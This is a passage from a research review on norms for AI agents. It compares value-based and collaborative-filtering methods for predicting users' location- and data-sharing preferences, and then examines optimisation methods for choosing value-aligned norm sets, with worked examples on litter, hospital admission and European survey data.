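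The answers also go out of date. *Acquiring Semantic Knowledge for User Model Updates via Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023) describes how an agent could ask what has changed when a user ignores its advice. The reason may be the weather, the user's mood or a lasting change of mind, so in some sample dialogues the agent asks whether this is a one-time exception. When 13 people discussed such dialogues in two focus groups, a main theme was that the agent's words can affect how users feel about themselves and about the agent. An agent that asks about every broken norm could therefore keep its model accurate but make its user feel judged.

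## Predicting which data sharing a user would accept

Asking users what they want can annoy them. It can also produce wrong answers, because people often say yes just to get rid of a question. In an example from *Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms*, someone asks a voice assistant about the weather, and the weather app first requests access to their contacts. They are in a hurry, so they agree to something they would normally refuse. The paper cites research in which people ignored cookie banners 70% of the time and clicked on them for privacy reasons only 10% of the time.

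An agent could skip many of these questions if it could predict the answers. Researchers have tested two main ways of predicting them with real people: comparing each option with the user's values, and looking at how similar users answered.

### Commitments between parents and children

*Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values* (Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues, 2018) studies an app that lets parents and children share their locations. Sharing can keep a child safe, but constant tracking reduces the child's privacy and independence. The dissertation *Normative Social Applications* (Kayal, 2017) notes that some commercial apps already offer rules such as "notify me whenever she is at this place", but these apps always carry out the rule, even in exceptional circumstances.

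Kayal and colleagues' app uses social commitments, which are norms that one person owes another. If a child accepts a parent's request, the child becomes the debtor of a commitment and the parent its creditor. The commitment requires or forbids the debtor to share or receive location data. It also names the other people involved and sets a place or period of time as a condition. In an earlier experiment with schoolchildren, Kayal found that adding commitments to the app improved its support for several of the children's values and harmed none of the others measured.

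In one example, Paul's eight-year-old daughter Mary is going to the park alone for the first time, so he asks her to share her location with him when she is there. Because Mary sends updates all day, he also asks her not to share her location during his meeting from 3 to 5 pm. If Mary arrives at the park at 4 pm, she cannot keep both commitments.

The app finds such conflicts by comparing the parts of the commitments. Two commitments $C_1$ and $C_2$ conflict if

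$$
\begin{aligned}
&debtor(C_1) = debtor(C_2), \quad type(C_1) \neq type(C_2), \quad action(C_1) = action(C_2),\\
&people(C_1) \cap people(C_2) \neq \emptyset, \quad \text{and their conditions overlap.}
\end{aligned}
$$

Mary is the debtor of both commitments. One obliges her to share her location and the other prohibits it, and both involve Paul. Two periods overlap if they have some time in common, and two places overlap only if they are the same. A place and a period always overlap, because the person might be at that place during that period. The app would therefore report a conflict even if Mary only ever went to the park in the morning. It would miss a conflict between a rule for the park and a rule for a playground inside it, because the definition treats places with different names as separate.

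The existing app resolves a conflict between commitments by following the more recent one. Kayal and colleagues wanted to find out whether the user's values could predict which commitment the user prefers. Under their model, the acceptable action is the one required by the commitment that best matches those values.

### Comparing value profiles

The model uses five values: friendship, privacy, safety, independence and responsibility. The user divides a pie chart among them to show how important each one is in general, and this chart is the user's general value profile. A second kind of pie chart, the commitment value profile, shows how much a particular commitment supports each value. The shares in each profile add up to 1.

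For each value $v$, the model measures how far each commitment's share is from the user's general share, and subtracts one distance from the other:

$$Pred(v) = |VP_{C_2}(v) - VP_g(v)| - |VP_{C_1}(v) - VP_g(v)|$$

Here $VP_g$ is the general profile. A positive result means $C_1$ is closer, so the value predicts that the user will prefer $C_1$. The following table applies the numbers from Kayal and colleagues' worked example to Paul. $C_1$ is the ban on sharing from 3 to 5 pm, and $C_2$ is the obligation to share at the park.

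| Value | Paul's general profile | Ban | Obligation | Distance of ban | Distance of obligation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Safety | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| Independence | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Responsibility | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Three values favour the ban, independence favours the obligation, and responsibility favours neither. (The paper gives 0.2 as the prediction for safety, but the correct result from its own numbers is 0.1.) Kayal and colleagues keep the five predictions separate. If the app added up the distances, the ban would win because its total is lower, at 0.4 against 0.6 for the obligation.

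This result is odd, because safety is Paul's most important value and the obligation supports it far more than the ban does. Yet safety counts against the obligation, because the obligation's share of 0.5 is further from Paul's 0.3 than the ban's 0.2 is. If the app multiplied each commitment's shares by Paul's and added up the results, the obligation would score 0.23 and the ban 0.21. The distance measure favours the commitment whose shares are closest to the user's, which may not be the one that best serves the user's priorities.

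The pie charts also cannot have negative slices, so a user cannot record that sharing a location demotes privacy. Because the slices always add up to a whole, a commitment that could save a child's life may have the same profile as one that makes her slightly safer.

### What predicted people's choices

Kayal and colleagues tested the model online with 396 adults from English-speaking countries, each of whom played either a parent or an eight-year-old child. Participants filled in a general value profile for their role, then read eight short scenarios. For each scenario, they made a commitment to solve the problem and filled in a profile for that commitment. The scenarios came in pairs designed to produce conflicts. When a conflict arose, participants moved a slider to show which commitment they preferred and by how much.

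This could have produced 1,584 conflicts, but in about a third of cases the participant did not create the two commitments the researchers expected, which left 1,067 conflicts. Participants preferred the more recent commitment in 65.5% of them, and tended to prefer obligations to prohibitions.

Kayal and colleagues then fitted eight statistical models to these choices. Some used the participant's own profile of each commitment, some used the average profile across all participants, and some used both. Every model that included values also used the participant's own general profile.

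| Information used | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Recency | 68.4% |
| Recency and values (own commitment profiles) | 72.3% |
| Recency and values (average commitment profiles) | 74.4% |
| Recency and values (both) | 75.1% |
| Recency and norm type | 77.6% |
| Recency, norm type and values (own commitment profiles) | 77.8% |
| Recency, norm type and values (average commitment profiles) | 77.0% |
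| Recency, norm type and values (both) | 77.9% |

Values improved on recency alone by up to 6.7 percentage points. Knowing which commitment was the obligation improved on it by 9.2 points, and adding values to that gained only another 0.3. Combining all three was the most accurate, and the contribution of values was statistically significant but very small. Norm type and values probably carry much of the same information. If people mostly want locations shared for safety and withheld for privacy, the type of norm already indicates which value is at stake.

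Safety was the most consistent predictor among the five values. Privacy was not a significant predictor in any of the models, which is surprising in a study of location sharing. Participants also rated privacy least consistently. When they filled in the general profile again at the end, the reliability score for privacy was 0.52, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the other values.

The average commitment profiles worked at least as well as the participants' own, because people largely agreed about which values each commitment supports. An app could therefore ask each user for a general profile once and take the commitment profiles from other people, instead of showing the user a pie chart for every new rule.

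The accuracy figures are probably too high. Kayal and colleagues do not report setting aside any conflicts for testing, so the figures measure how well the models fit the same choices used to build them. The models also estimated each participant's general tendency to prefer earlier or later commitments, which an app would not know for a new user. The more recent commitment always appeared on the right of the slider, so some of the apparent effect of recency may be due to position.

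The study also does not show how often people prefer the closest commitment. The statistical models gave each value its own weight, whereas an app that followed the simple rule would weight all five distances equally. Finally, the participants judged commitments that they had requested themselves, so in the park example the model predicts what Paul wants, although the location is Mary's. Kayal and colleagues expect that predicting Mary's preference would also require information about her values and her father's authority over her.

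### Borrowing answers from similar users

Serramia, Seymour and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms*, predict a user's preferences without using values. They argue that methods for deriving norms from values need information that is hard for a smart device to obtain, such as the user's value ordering and a measure of how far each action serves those values. They instead use collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend products bought by customers with similar tastes. If two people have given the same answers about sharing data, they will probably agree about other cases.

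The data come from a survey by Abdi, Zhan and colleagues (2021), *Privacy Norms for Smart Home Personal Assistants*. In it, 1,737 people rated how acceptable it would be for a voice assistant to share certain data in certain situations, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (completely acceptable). The 825 questions combined 15 types of data, such as emails and bank details, with various recipients, purposes and conditions. Each person answered about 170 questions, so most of each person's preferences are unknown.

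Serramia and colleagues describe the method with preferences from −1 (total disapproval) to 1 (total approval). To compare two users, the program adds up the differences between their answers to the questions that both have answered:

$$sep(u_1,u_2) = \sum_{x \in C} |p_{u_1}(x) - p_{u_2}(x)|$$

where $C$ is the set of those questions and $p_u(x)$ is user $u$'s answer to question $x$. In the paper's example, three users have given some of their views on sharing data with three recipients:

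| User | Assistant's manufacturer | Internet provider | Developers of third-party apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | −1 | −1 | Unknown |
| User 2 | −1 | Unknown | −1 |
| User 3 | 1 | Unknown | 1 |

To predict what user 1 thinks about app developers, the program compares the answers about the manufacturer, the only recipient that user 1 and each of the others have rated. User 1 is at a distance of 0 from user 2 and 2 from user 3, so the program uses user 2's answer about app developers and predicts −1. With more users, it averages the answers of everyone who is close enough. If there are too few of them, it adds the next closest users until it reaches a minimum number.

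The program then turns the predicted preference into a norm. In the simplest version, a preference of −0.25 or lower produces a prohibition, and one of 0.25 or higher produces a permission, which makes the sharing acceptable. Between the two thresholds there is no norm, and the device can ask the user. The researchers' earlier proposal turned a strong preference for an action into an obligation to perform it. A permission is safer because someone who doesn't mind sharing their emails may still not want the assistant to send them whenever it can.

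Another version adjusts the thresholds to the program's confidence in its prediction. When it has no confidence, only predictions of −1 and 1 produce norms. When it has full confidence, the thresholds move to about −0.67 for a prohibition and 0.33 for a permission. A prediction of 0.4 then permits sharing, but one of −0.4 does not prohibit it. For private data, one would expect the stricter test to apply to permissions, and Serramia and colleagues suggest elsewhere in the paper that prohibitions should be easier to create in sensitive contexts.

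### How close the predictions came

To test the method, Serramia and colleagues picked 347 people at random and hid a fifth of their answers, about 35 each. The program compared these people with the remaining 1,390, using only 40% of everyone's answers to make the task more realistic. It predicted the hidden answers by averaging those of at least the five most similar people. The researchers compared the results with random guesses and with the average answer of everyone in the survey. They also repeated the test with people whose answers varied more, since someone who answers nearly every question the same way is easy to predict.

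| People tested | Similar users | Survey average | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.60 | 1.04 | 1.61 |
| Only people with varied answers | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.58 |
| The 100 people with the most varied answers | 0.75 | 1.29 | 1.88 |

The numbers are average errors in points on the five-point scale. Predictions based on similar users had about 40% less error than the survey average in all three tests. With thresholds of −0.25 and 0.25, a prediction must be off by at least one point on this scale to turn what should be a prohibition into a permission, and few errors were larger than that.

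The method could also recognise minority views. On average, people opposed letting the assistant's provider have data about their video calls, even if they could delete it later (2.44 out of 5), but in many cases it still correctly predicted that a particular person would be in favour.

The program's confidence also predicted the size of its errors fairly well, with a correlation of −0.67 in the main test. This correlation came almost entirely from how much the similar users agreed with one another, and how similar they were to the person in question hardly mattered.

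One weakness of the separation measure is that it adds up differences without dividing by the number of shared questions. Someone who differs from the user by one point on each of five shared questions has a separation of 5. Someone who differs by one point on six of 60 shared questions has a separation of 6, and so counts as less similar despite agreeing with the user on 90% of them. Serramia and colleagues require at least five shared questions, which excludes only the worst cases. Averaging the differences might select better neighbours.

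They also showed predicted norms to 47 new participants, mixed with norms that permitted or prohibited sharing at random. Participants rated the predicted norms 3.78 out of 5 for appropriateness and the random ones 3.40. The difference is statistically significant but modest. Random norms often match what a person wants by chance, which may explain part of their high rating. People may also accept most norms that look reasonable, in which case asking them to approve a predicted norm would catch few mistakes.

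### Predicting permissions for AI agents

More recent studies use language models, often together with the user's earlier decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant for tasks such as booking flights and managing money. For each piece of data, participants could choose to share it always, share it this once, refuse this once, or never share it. Wu and colleagues then tried to predict only the "always" and "never" answers, leaving out the cases where people wanted the assistant to ask again.

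Collaborative filtering was right 83.3% of the time. A language model given the user's earlier decisions, along with facts such as their age and how much they valued privacy, was right 84.4% of the time. Adding the most confident results of collaborative filtering to the model's input raised its accuracy to 85.1%. The two sources therefore overlap a great deal, as norm type and values do in the family study.

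Without the user's own earlier decisions, the combined system was right only 66.9% of the time, while approving every request would have been right 69% of the time. Decisions from one to four earlier tasks raised the accuracy to 77.7%. Even with the full history, the system would have shared data in 15% of the cases where the user would have refused. Accuracy reached 94.4% when the system answered only when it was confident, but this left about three quarters of the requests for the user to decide.

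Accuracy also varied widely between users. Every prediction was correct for about one in eight of them, while only 49% were correct for one person who shared freely in areas such as travel and health but not in finance or shopping. The language model tended to follow recommendations from similar users even when those recommendations were wrong, so its predictions for someone with unusual preferences could reflect other people's preferences instead.

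*Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by relying only on the user's own past decisions. Its system, ARIEL, uses these decisions as precedents. If a user let an agent give a bank their full social security number to open an account, they would presumably also let it give the bank part of the number for the same purpose. Likewise, refusing to share something implies refusing to share anything more sensitive.

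ARIEL first has a language model rank types of data by sensitivity, recipients by trustworthiness, and so on, based on the user's decisions and, where those give no information, on general expectations. It then looks for earlier requests that differ from the new one in at most one respect and applies the rule to each. If the precedents disagree, it follows the majority. If there is a tie or no precedent applies, ARIEL asks the user.

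Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on Abdi and colleagues' survey and on a similar survey about student records. They found that past decisions predicted people's answers much better than general privacy norms did. ARIEL's best result was on the student records, where it reduced the error in identifying acceptable requests by 40.6% compared with a language model that read the same decisions and could also decline to answer. This comparison excludes the requests that each system left undecided. ARIEL's decisions are easy to check because a user can see which precedent led to each one. But a single ranking of recipients by trust is too simple for many people. For example, a patient may tell her doctor some things that she hides from her sister, and tell her sister other things that she wouldn't share with her doctor.

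People's answers also depend on how an agent shares information. In *CIDER*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed 169 people situations in which someone passes on private information in a way that breaks general privacy norms. Each situation had nine versions, which varied in how much detail they gave and how likely they were to identify the person concerned. Participants accepted 74% of the vaguest, anonymous versions but only 29% of the most detailed ones that identified the person. Overall they accepted half of the versions, so an agent that enforced the general norms would often have been stricter than its user.

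Given six earlier sets of a person's answers as examples, the best language model, GPT-5.4, predicted 72% of new answers correctly. This is lower than Wu and colleagues' figure, but approvals and refusals were evenly balanced here, so always predicting approval would have been right only half the time. Examples improved accuracy by up to 11 points, but the improvement was often uneven across the two kinds of error, wrongly sharing information and wrongly withholding it. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved evenly on both.

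General information about a user is much less helpful than past decisions. In *PrivacySIM*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) asked nine language models to predict how 1,000 real people had answered questions about sharing data with AI systems, given descriptions of those people. The best model was right 40.4% of the time, mostly on scales with four or five options. People's previous experience with AI often predicted their answers better than their stated attitudes to privacy did. *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences* (2025) similarly notes no evidence that a widely used questionnaire for sorting people by privacy attitude reliably predicts their reactions to specific situations.

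### Values or other people's answers

The results of the two main studies are not directly comparable, because Kayal and colleagues predicted a choice between two commitments, while Serramia and colleagues predicted a rating on a scale. None of the studies described here compared predictions from a ranking of values with predictions from similar users' answers on the same people. The evidence so far is stronger for using answers, since similar users' answers predicted clearly better than the survey average, whereas values added almost nothing to a model that already included the norm type.

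Values still have an advantage when an agent has to explain its decisions. Paul can consider and dispute a reason like "You care about Mary's independence", whereas "People who usually agree with you said no" gives him nothing to discuss. However, an app that used Kayal and colleagues' most accurate model would usually decide by recency and norm type, so an explanation in terms of independence would often be untrue.

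Values may also help with new kinds of data. If a watch gains a sensor that records sleep, collaborative filtering can't predict whether the wearer would share sleep data, because nobody has yet answered questions about it. The wearer's ranking of privacy and safety still applies, provided someone can judge how sharing this data would affect each value. Kayal and colleagues' participants largely agreed on such judgements, so a small group of people might be enough to make them. But this advantage is unproven, because the study covered a single domain and 16 fixed scenarios. Language models are another option, since they can compare unfamiliar data with data the user has already made decisions about.

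Collaborative filtering needs no theory of what people value, and it works even if users cannot explain their preferences. However, it needs many users and many answers from each, and it reproduces the patterns in those answers whether they come from preference or habit. Serramia and colleagues used a research survey in which people had no reason to rush, but a real device would probably collect answers from the consent requests that people accept without thinking. It would then use those habitual answers to predict what similar users would accept.

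Users' answers can also be mistaken. In Wu and colleagues' study, when participants wrongly believed that a task required a piece of data, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. A system that predicted these answers perfectly would share the unnecessary data too.

Language models, like collaborative filtering, can copy the majority. When Flemings and Annavaram gave language models no information about a user, the models defaulted to predictions for an average person. These were right about 40% of the time for people with moderate concerns and experience, but only 34% for those most concerned about privacy. By contrast, Serramia and colleagues' program can serve a minority well if enough of its members have answered. However, it treats each device as having one user, although families often share a speaker and may need norms that all of them can accept.

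Kayal and colleagues' average profiles suggest a way to combine the two approaches. People mostly agree on how a commitment affects each value but differ in how they rank the values, so a system can take the effects from other people's judgements and the ranking from the user. In the family study, this was slightly more accurate than taking both from the user (74.4% compared with 72.3%).

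## Choosing a society's norms to fit its values

A city council, an online forum or the designer of a multi-agent system has to choose one set of norms for everybody, unlike a family's app, which can fit its norms to Paul or to Mary. In *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018) treat this as a selection problem, in which a decision maker has candidate norms and a ranking of the society's values, and wants the subset of norms that best serves those values. An action is then acceptable if it complies with every norm in the chosen subset.

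They suggest using the method for Parlement et Citoyens, a website where French citizens propose articles for new laws. By November 2017, the site had completed 11 consultations and gathered 1,411 proposals. Just 20 proposals can form over a million subsets, and many of these are useless because their norms contradict or repeat one another.

### Which norms can stand together

The 2018 paper defines three relations between norms and illustrates them with rules for an airport border. Two norms are exclusive if they cannot both be in force. For example, a rule that lets all passengers cross without formalities excludes a rule that requires them to register their passports. Two norms are substitutable if either can replace the other, such as a rule requiring passport registration and a rule requiring a form that collects the same information. One norm generalises another if it covers everything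 the other covers. A rule that all passengers must fill in the form generalises a rule that local residents must.

A set of norms is sound if it contains no conflicts and no redundancy. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the set includes norm $n_i$ and 0 if it does not. Most of the constraints then have the form

$$x_i + x_j \le 1$$

which stops the set from including both norms. This applies to every exclusive pair, every pair linked by a chain of substitutions, and every pair in which one norm generalises the other, directly or through norms in between. A set also may not include all of a norm's direct special cases, such as one rule for locals and another for visitors, because together they amount to the general norm.

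The constraints catch only the conflicts that someone has listed. In the airport example, the society prefers free movement to safety, and one of the two best sets reported lets all passengers cross freely but requires locals to fill in the form. The constraints miss this contradiction because the list of exclusive pairs includes the general rule about forms but not its special cases. By the paper's formula, the permission to cross would also score better alone, since the rule about forms demotes free movement.

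The doctoral thesis *Value-aligned norm selection* (Serramia Amoros, 2021) drops substitutability and derives the other relations between norms from the actions they regulate. Two norms are incompatible if they allow actions that an agent cannot do together, or if one forbids what the other allows. The decision maker then only needs to know how the actions relate to each other.

### From judging actions to scoring norms

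In the 2018 version, the decision maker rates how far each norm promotes or demotes each value, on a scale from −1 to 1. In *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (2023), Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues instead calculate these ratings from judgements about actions. They follow a tradition in moral philosophy in which a norm promotes a value if it requires or permits actions that are good by that value, or prohibits actions that are bad by it.

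For each value $v$ and action $a$, the decision maker gives two numbers from −1 to 1. The value judgement function $\alpha^+_v(a)$ measures how praiseworthy performing the action is, and $\alpha^-_v(a)$ measures how praiseworthy not performing it is. There are two functions because failing to do something good is not always bad. For example, giving to charity is praiseworthy, but few people would condemn someone for not giving. The only restriction is that the two numbers cannot both be positive or both be negative.

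The norm promotion function then gives the degree to which a norm $n$ promotes a value:

$$
\pi(v,n) =
\begin{cases}
\dfrac{\alpha^+_v(a) - \alpha^-_v(a)}{2} & \text{if } n \text{ obliges } a\\[2ex]
\varepsilon \cdot \dfrac{\alpha^+_v(a) - \alpha^-_v(a)}{2} & \text{if } n \text{ permits } a\\[2ex]
-\dfrac{\alpha^+_v(a) - \alpha^-_v(a)}{2} & \text{if } n \text{ prohibits } a
\end{cases}
$$

The decision maker chooses $\varepsilon$, a number from 0 to 1 that determines how much a permission counts compared with an obligation.

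Each value also needs a weight, $r(v)$, which comes from the ranking. The lowest rank gets a weight of 1, and every higher rank gets one more than the sum of the ranks below it, so the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Values that tie share a weight. The score of a set of norms $\Omega$ is

$$va(\Omega) = \sum_{n \in \Omega} \sum_{v \in V} \pi(v,n)\, r(v)$$

and the aim is to find the sound set with the highest score. By this measure, a norm is value-aligned if its own score is above zero. Because the scores simply add up, a standard solver can maximise $\sum_i x_i \, va(\{n_i\})$ under the constraints.

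The 2018 version also tries to represent as many of the proposals as possible and to keep costs down within a budget. The decision maker sets how much these aims weigh relative to the society's values. This version accepts a partial ordering of values, but it decides at random which of two tied or unranked values weighs more, so two runs could choose different norms for the same society. The later versions avoid this by requiring a complete ranking, with ties allowed.

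### Litter in the street

Serramia Amoros illustrates the method with agents who walk to work along a street where litter may block their way. An agent can throw the litter aside, which is quick but may hit someone, or take it to a bin. The thesis judges these actions by two values, civility and timeliness:

| Action | Civility: do it | Civility: skip it | Timeliness: do it | Timeliness: skip it |
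|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw litter aside | −0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | −1 |
| Throw it aside when nobody is near | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Take it to a bin | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose civility ranks first, so it has a weight of 2 and timeliness a weight of 1, and permissions count half as much as obligations. Four of the thesis's seven candidate norms then score as follows:

| Norm | Civility | Timeliness | Score |
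|---|---|---|---|
| $n_1$: Permit throwing | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| $n_2$: Prohibit throwing | 0.8 | −1 | 0.6 |
| $n_3$: Permit throwing when nobody is near | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| $n_4$: Permit taking litter to a bin | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

For the prohibition, subtracting 0.8 from −0.8 and halving the result gives −0.8, which becomes 0.8 when the sign is reversed. Doubling this for civility gives 1.6, and subtracting 1 for timeliness leaves 0.6.

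The solver has to maximise $-0.3x_1 + 0.6x_2 + 0.65x_3 + 0.25x_4$. Under the thesis's definitions, the only two of these norms that are compatible are the prohibition on throwing and the permission to use a bin. Their combined score is 0.85, which is higher than the 0.65 for the highest-scoring single norm, the permission to throw when nobody is near.

The other three candidates are obligations, one for each action. Under the formula above, the obligation to throw litter aside when nobody is near would score highest, at 1.3. The thesis instead uses a second promotion function, designed for what philosophers call supererogatory acts, which are good but go beyond duty. This function reduces the benefit of an obligation when there is little blame for skipping the action, and sets it to zero when there is none. It leaves the scores of permissions and prohibitions unchanged. The obligation to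 throw when nobody is near then scores only 0.25, and the ban on throwing and the permission to use a bin win among all seven candidates.

If timeliness ranks first, the best of these four norms is the permission to throw the litter aside when nobody is near, which scores 0.7. With all seven candidates and the second promotion function, the best norm is an obligation to throw the litter aside whether or not anyone is in the way, which scores 1.2. The method applies whatever ranking it is given and does not separately check whether the result is decent.

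The definition of a conflict also excludes what may be the most sensible rule for this street, a ban on throwing except when nobody is near. By the thesis's numbers, the ban and its exception would score 1.25 together. But the definition makes a ban incompatible with permission for a special case, so a sound set can never contain a general rule and its exception as separate norms. Tielman and colleagues avoid this problem by giving priority to the more specific norm. Here, a designer would have to foresee the exception and write it into the ban. The definition even makes permission to use a bin incompatible with permission to throw safely, although an agent with both permissions could simply choose between them.

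The choice of promotion function would also change the result in *Encoding Ethics*, which uses the first function and another version of this game. The winning norm there obliges agents to clean up litter in their way, even though the paper treats not cleaning up as neutral for civility because the litter isn't the agent's. With the second function, the obligation's score would fall from 0.3 to −0.5, and none of the three candidate norms would be worth adopting.

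### When the numbers are missing

A decision maker may know that a norm promotes safety without being able to say by how much. For such cases, Serramia Amoros developed a method that needs only the ranking of the values and a list of which norms promote which values.

The method first ranks the norms. It counts how many of the top-ranked values each norm promotes, then how many of the second-ranked values, and so on. Of any two norms, the one with the higher count at the first rank where their counts differ is better. This rule, called lex-cel, comes from social choice theory, which studies how to combine preferences.

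It then ranks sets of norms in the same way, counting how many norms of the best rank each set contains, then how many of the next. Serramia Amoros calls this rule anti-lex-cel and proves that it is the only one that meets four conditions. If one norm is better than another, the set containing only the first must be better than the set containing only the second. Renaming the norms must not change the ranking. Adding norms to a set that is at least as good as another must make it strictly better. A worse set must not overtake a better one by gaining norms that rank below everything in the better set.

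In an airport example, permission to cross the border and a ban on baggage scans promote free movement, while obligations to show a passport and have baggage scanned promote safety. The permission conflicts with the passport obligation, and the ban conflicts with the scanning obligation. If free movement ranks first, the method selects the permission and the ban. If safety ranks first, it selects the two obligations. If the values tie, four pairs are equally good, and the decision maker has to pick one.

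The method can avoid listing every set by giving the solver weights, derived entirely from the ranking, that make each norm count for more than all lower-ranked norms together. Here, each norm that promotes the preferred value gets a weight of 3, and each of the others gets 1.

This simple version ignores harm, so Serramia Amoros also developed one with labels, such as "high promotion" and "demotion". At each rank of values, it compares the strongest labels first and subtracts demotions from promotions of the same strength. It discards any norm that ranks no higher than an imaginary norm with no effect on any value. The thesis tests this version on norms that permit or prohibit admission to a hospital, with the right to life ranked above austerity. The numbers in brackets are those used for the numerical method:

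| Norm | Right to life | Austerity | Numerical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everybody | High promotion (1) | High demotion (−1) | 1 |
| Refuse everybody | High demotion (−1) | High promotion (1) | −1 |
| Admit the young | Promotion (0.7) | Demotion (−0.2) | 1.2 |
| Refuse the elderly | High demotion (−0.8) | High promotion (0.8) | −0.8 |

The numerical method selects only the permission to admit the young, which leaves the elderly without any rule. The method with labels selects the permission to admit everybody. The simple version, without labels, would give a worse result than either by admitting the young and refusing the elderly, because it records that refusing the elderly saves money but not that it endangers their lives.

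Serramia Amoros presents this as evidence that numbers can bias the choice. The numerical result is fragile, since admitting everybody would win if admitting the young promoted the right to life by 0.55 instead of 0.7. Labels are easier to supply than numbers, but a single doubtful label can still decide the outcome. If the label for how admitting the young affects the right to life changed from "promotion" to "high promotion", that norm would tie with admitting everybody on the right to life and win on austerity, so the method with labels would also admit only the young.

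### Norms for three countries

In *Encoding Ethics*, Serramia and colleagues applied the numerical method to data from the 2017 European Values Study, a large survey. They considered two values, religion and permissiveness, and four norms, which permit or prohibit adoption by homosexual couples and divorce when it is justified.

They divided the respondents in each country by whether religion was important to them, and used each group's share as the weight of its value. They based the judgements of adoption on answers about whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, and the judgements of divorce on answers about whether it can be justified. They took the judgements for religion from religious people's answers and the judgements for permissiveness from everyone else's. They assumed that skipping an action is exactly as bad as performing it is good.

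| Country | Religion important | Score for permitting adoption | Score for permitting divorce | Norms chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 31% | 0.56 | 0.70 | Permit both |
| Czech Republic | 22% | 0.07 | 0.25 | Permit both |
| Albania | 72% | −0.62 | −0.29 | Prohibit both |

Serramia and colleagues conclude that a ranking of values is not enough, because societies also interpret the same value differently. For instance, religious Swedes were more favourable to both actions than non-religious Albanians. However, this also suggests that the two groups' answers are a poor measure of the two values. The method takes non-religious Albanians' disapproval of divorce to mean that permissiveness counts against it, although it is hard to see how permissiveness could.

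The values have little effect on the result. The calculation multiplies each group's average answer by its share of the population, so the score for permitting an action is in effect the average answer of all respondents. Asking whether the average respondent approves would give the same recommendations. Reversing the ranking of the values, and their weights with it, would change only one of the six decisions, on adoption in the Czech Republic, because both groups leaned the same way in the other five. Serramia and colleagues offer the study as an illustration, and it shows that the method can use survey data, but not that the method chooses better norms than a simple poll.

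### How many norms a solver can handle

Finding the best sound set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case. In Serramia and colleagues' tests on random problems, the hardest settings without values took about 1.6 seconds with 500 norms, 7 seconds with 1,000 and 280 seconds with 5,000. Adding values made little difference. With 5,000 norms, the median time rose from 199 to 227 seconds when norms were linked to values at random. The median fell slightly when at least half the norms supported less preferred values, because the solver could discard weak norms early.

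The relations between norms matter more. When the solver picks a general norm, it can rule out all its special cases at once, while conflicts leave it with more combinations to check. In later tests, Serramia Amoros found that problems were hardest when about a tenth of the pairs of norms were related and most of those relations were conflicts. Problems of medium difficulty with 5,000 norms took less than a minute, but hard ones with more than 3,000 norms took over an hour.

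A solver could therefore probably handle the 1,411 French proposals. Preparing the input would be harder, because there are almost a million pairs of proposals to check for conflicts and overlaps. With ten values, the 2018 version would also need over 14,000 ratings. Serramia and colleagues planned to automate the search for relations between proposals, but this would not produce the ratings.

### What the methods take for granted

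In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar assume that a policy maker knows the subject well enough to supply the candidate norms, the relations between them, their effects on values and the ranking of the values. They accept that numerical ratings are hard to find and can be arbitrary, and recommend labels instead. Labels make the policy maker's task easier, but the policy maker still makes every judgement. In the hospital example, whoever labels the norm on admitting the young also decides whether the chosen permission covers the elderly.

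They also object to numbers because scores add up. Six norms that each score 0.2 on minor values together outscore a norm that scores 1 by promoting the most important value. If the two options conflict, the society adopts the six mediocre norms instead of the good one. The ranking method prevents this because no number of lower-ranked norms can outweigh a higher-ranked one. However, it gives more important values the same absolute priority that causes trouble in value-based argumentation. Under the method with labels, a norm that slightly promotes the top value is worth adopting even if it severely demotes every other value.

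Neither method accounts for how norms work together. A passport check and a baggage scan may each make an airport safer, but the scan may add little once the passport check is in place. The numerical method adds their full scores anyway, and the ranking method always ranks a sound set higher if it includes an extra beneficial norm. Both therefore tend to select more rules than a society needs. The budget in the 2018 version can limit this, although that version also rewards including more of the proposals.

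People who disagree with the society's ranking of values have little protection. *Value-aligned AI* justifies using a single ranking by arguing that a society should be regulated according to its own values. But in the survey example, the majority sets the ranking, and the norms then bind everyone, including the couples who want to adopt. Serramia and colleagues also say that every candidate norm should be acceptable by itself, so a policy maker could leave out a norm that violates someone's rights. The minority's protection would then depend on the policy maker's conscience rather than on the method. *Encoding Ethics* points to separate work on combining individual value systems into a shared one, which raises the question of how to settle disagreement among people.

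Finally, the methods score norms as if everyone will obey them. *Value-aligned AI* argues that aligning norms with a society's values will also align behaviour, because norms regulate behaviour. This follows only if agents comply, and in a normative multi-agent system they can choose not to. The 2018 version can include the cost of enforcement, but spending more on it does not change how far a norm promotes a value.

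Compliance could easily change the choice of norms. Suppose only half the agents in the street obey the ban on throwing litter, and this halves its score to 0.3. The ban and the permission to use a bin would then score 0.55 together, less than the 0.65 for permitting agents to throw litter when nobody is near. A designer would have to observe or simulate the society to find out how many agents would obey. Other researchers measure alignment by the outcomes of such simulations.

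## Designing norms by simulating their effects on values

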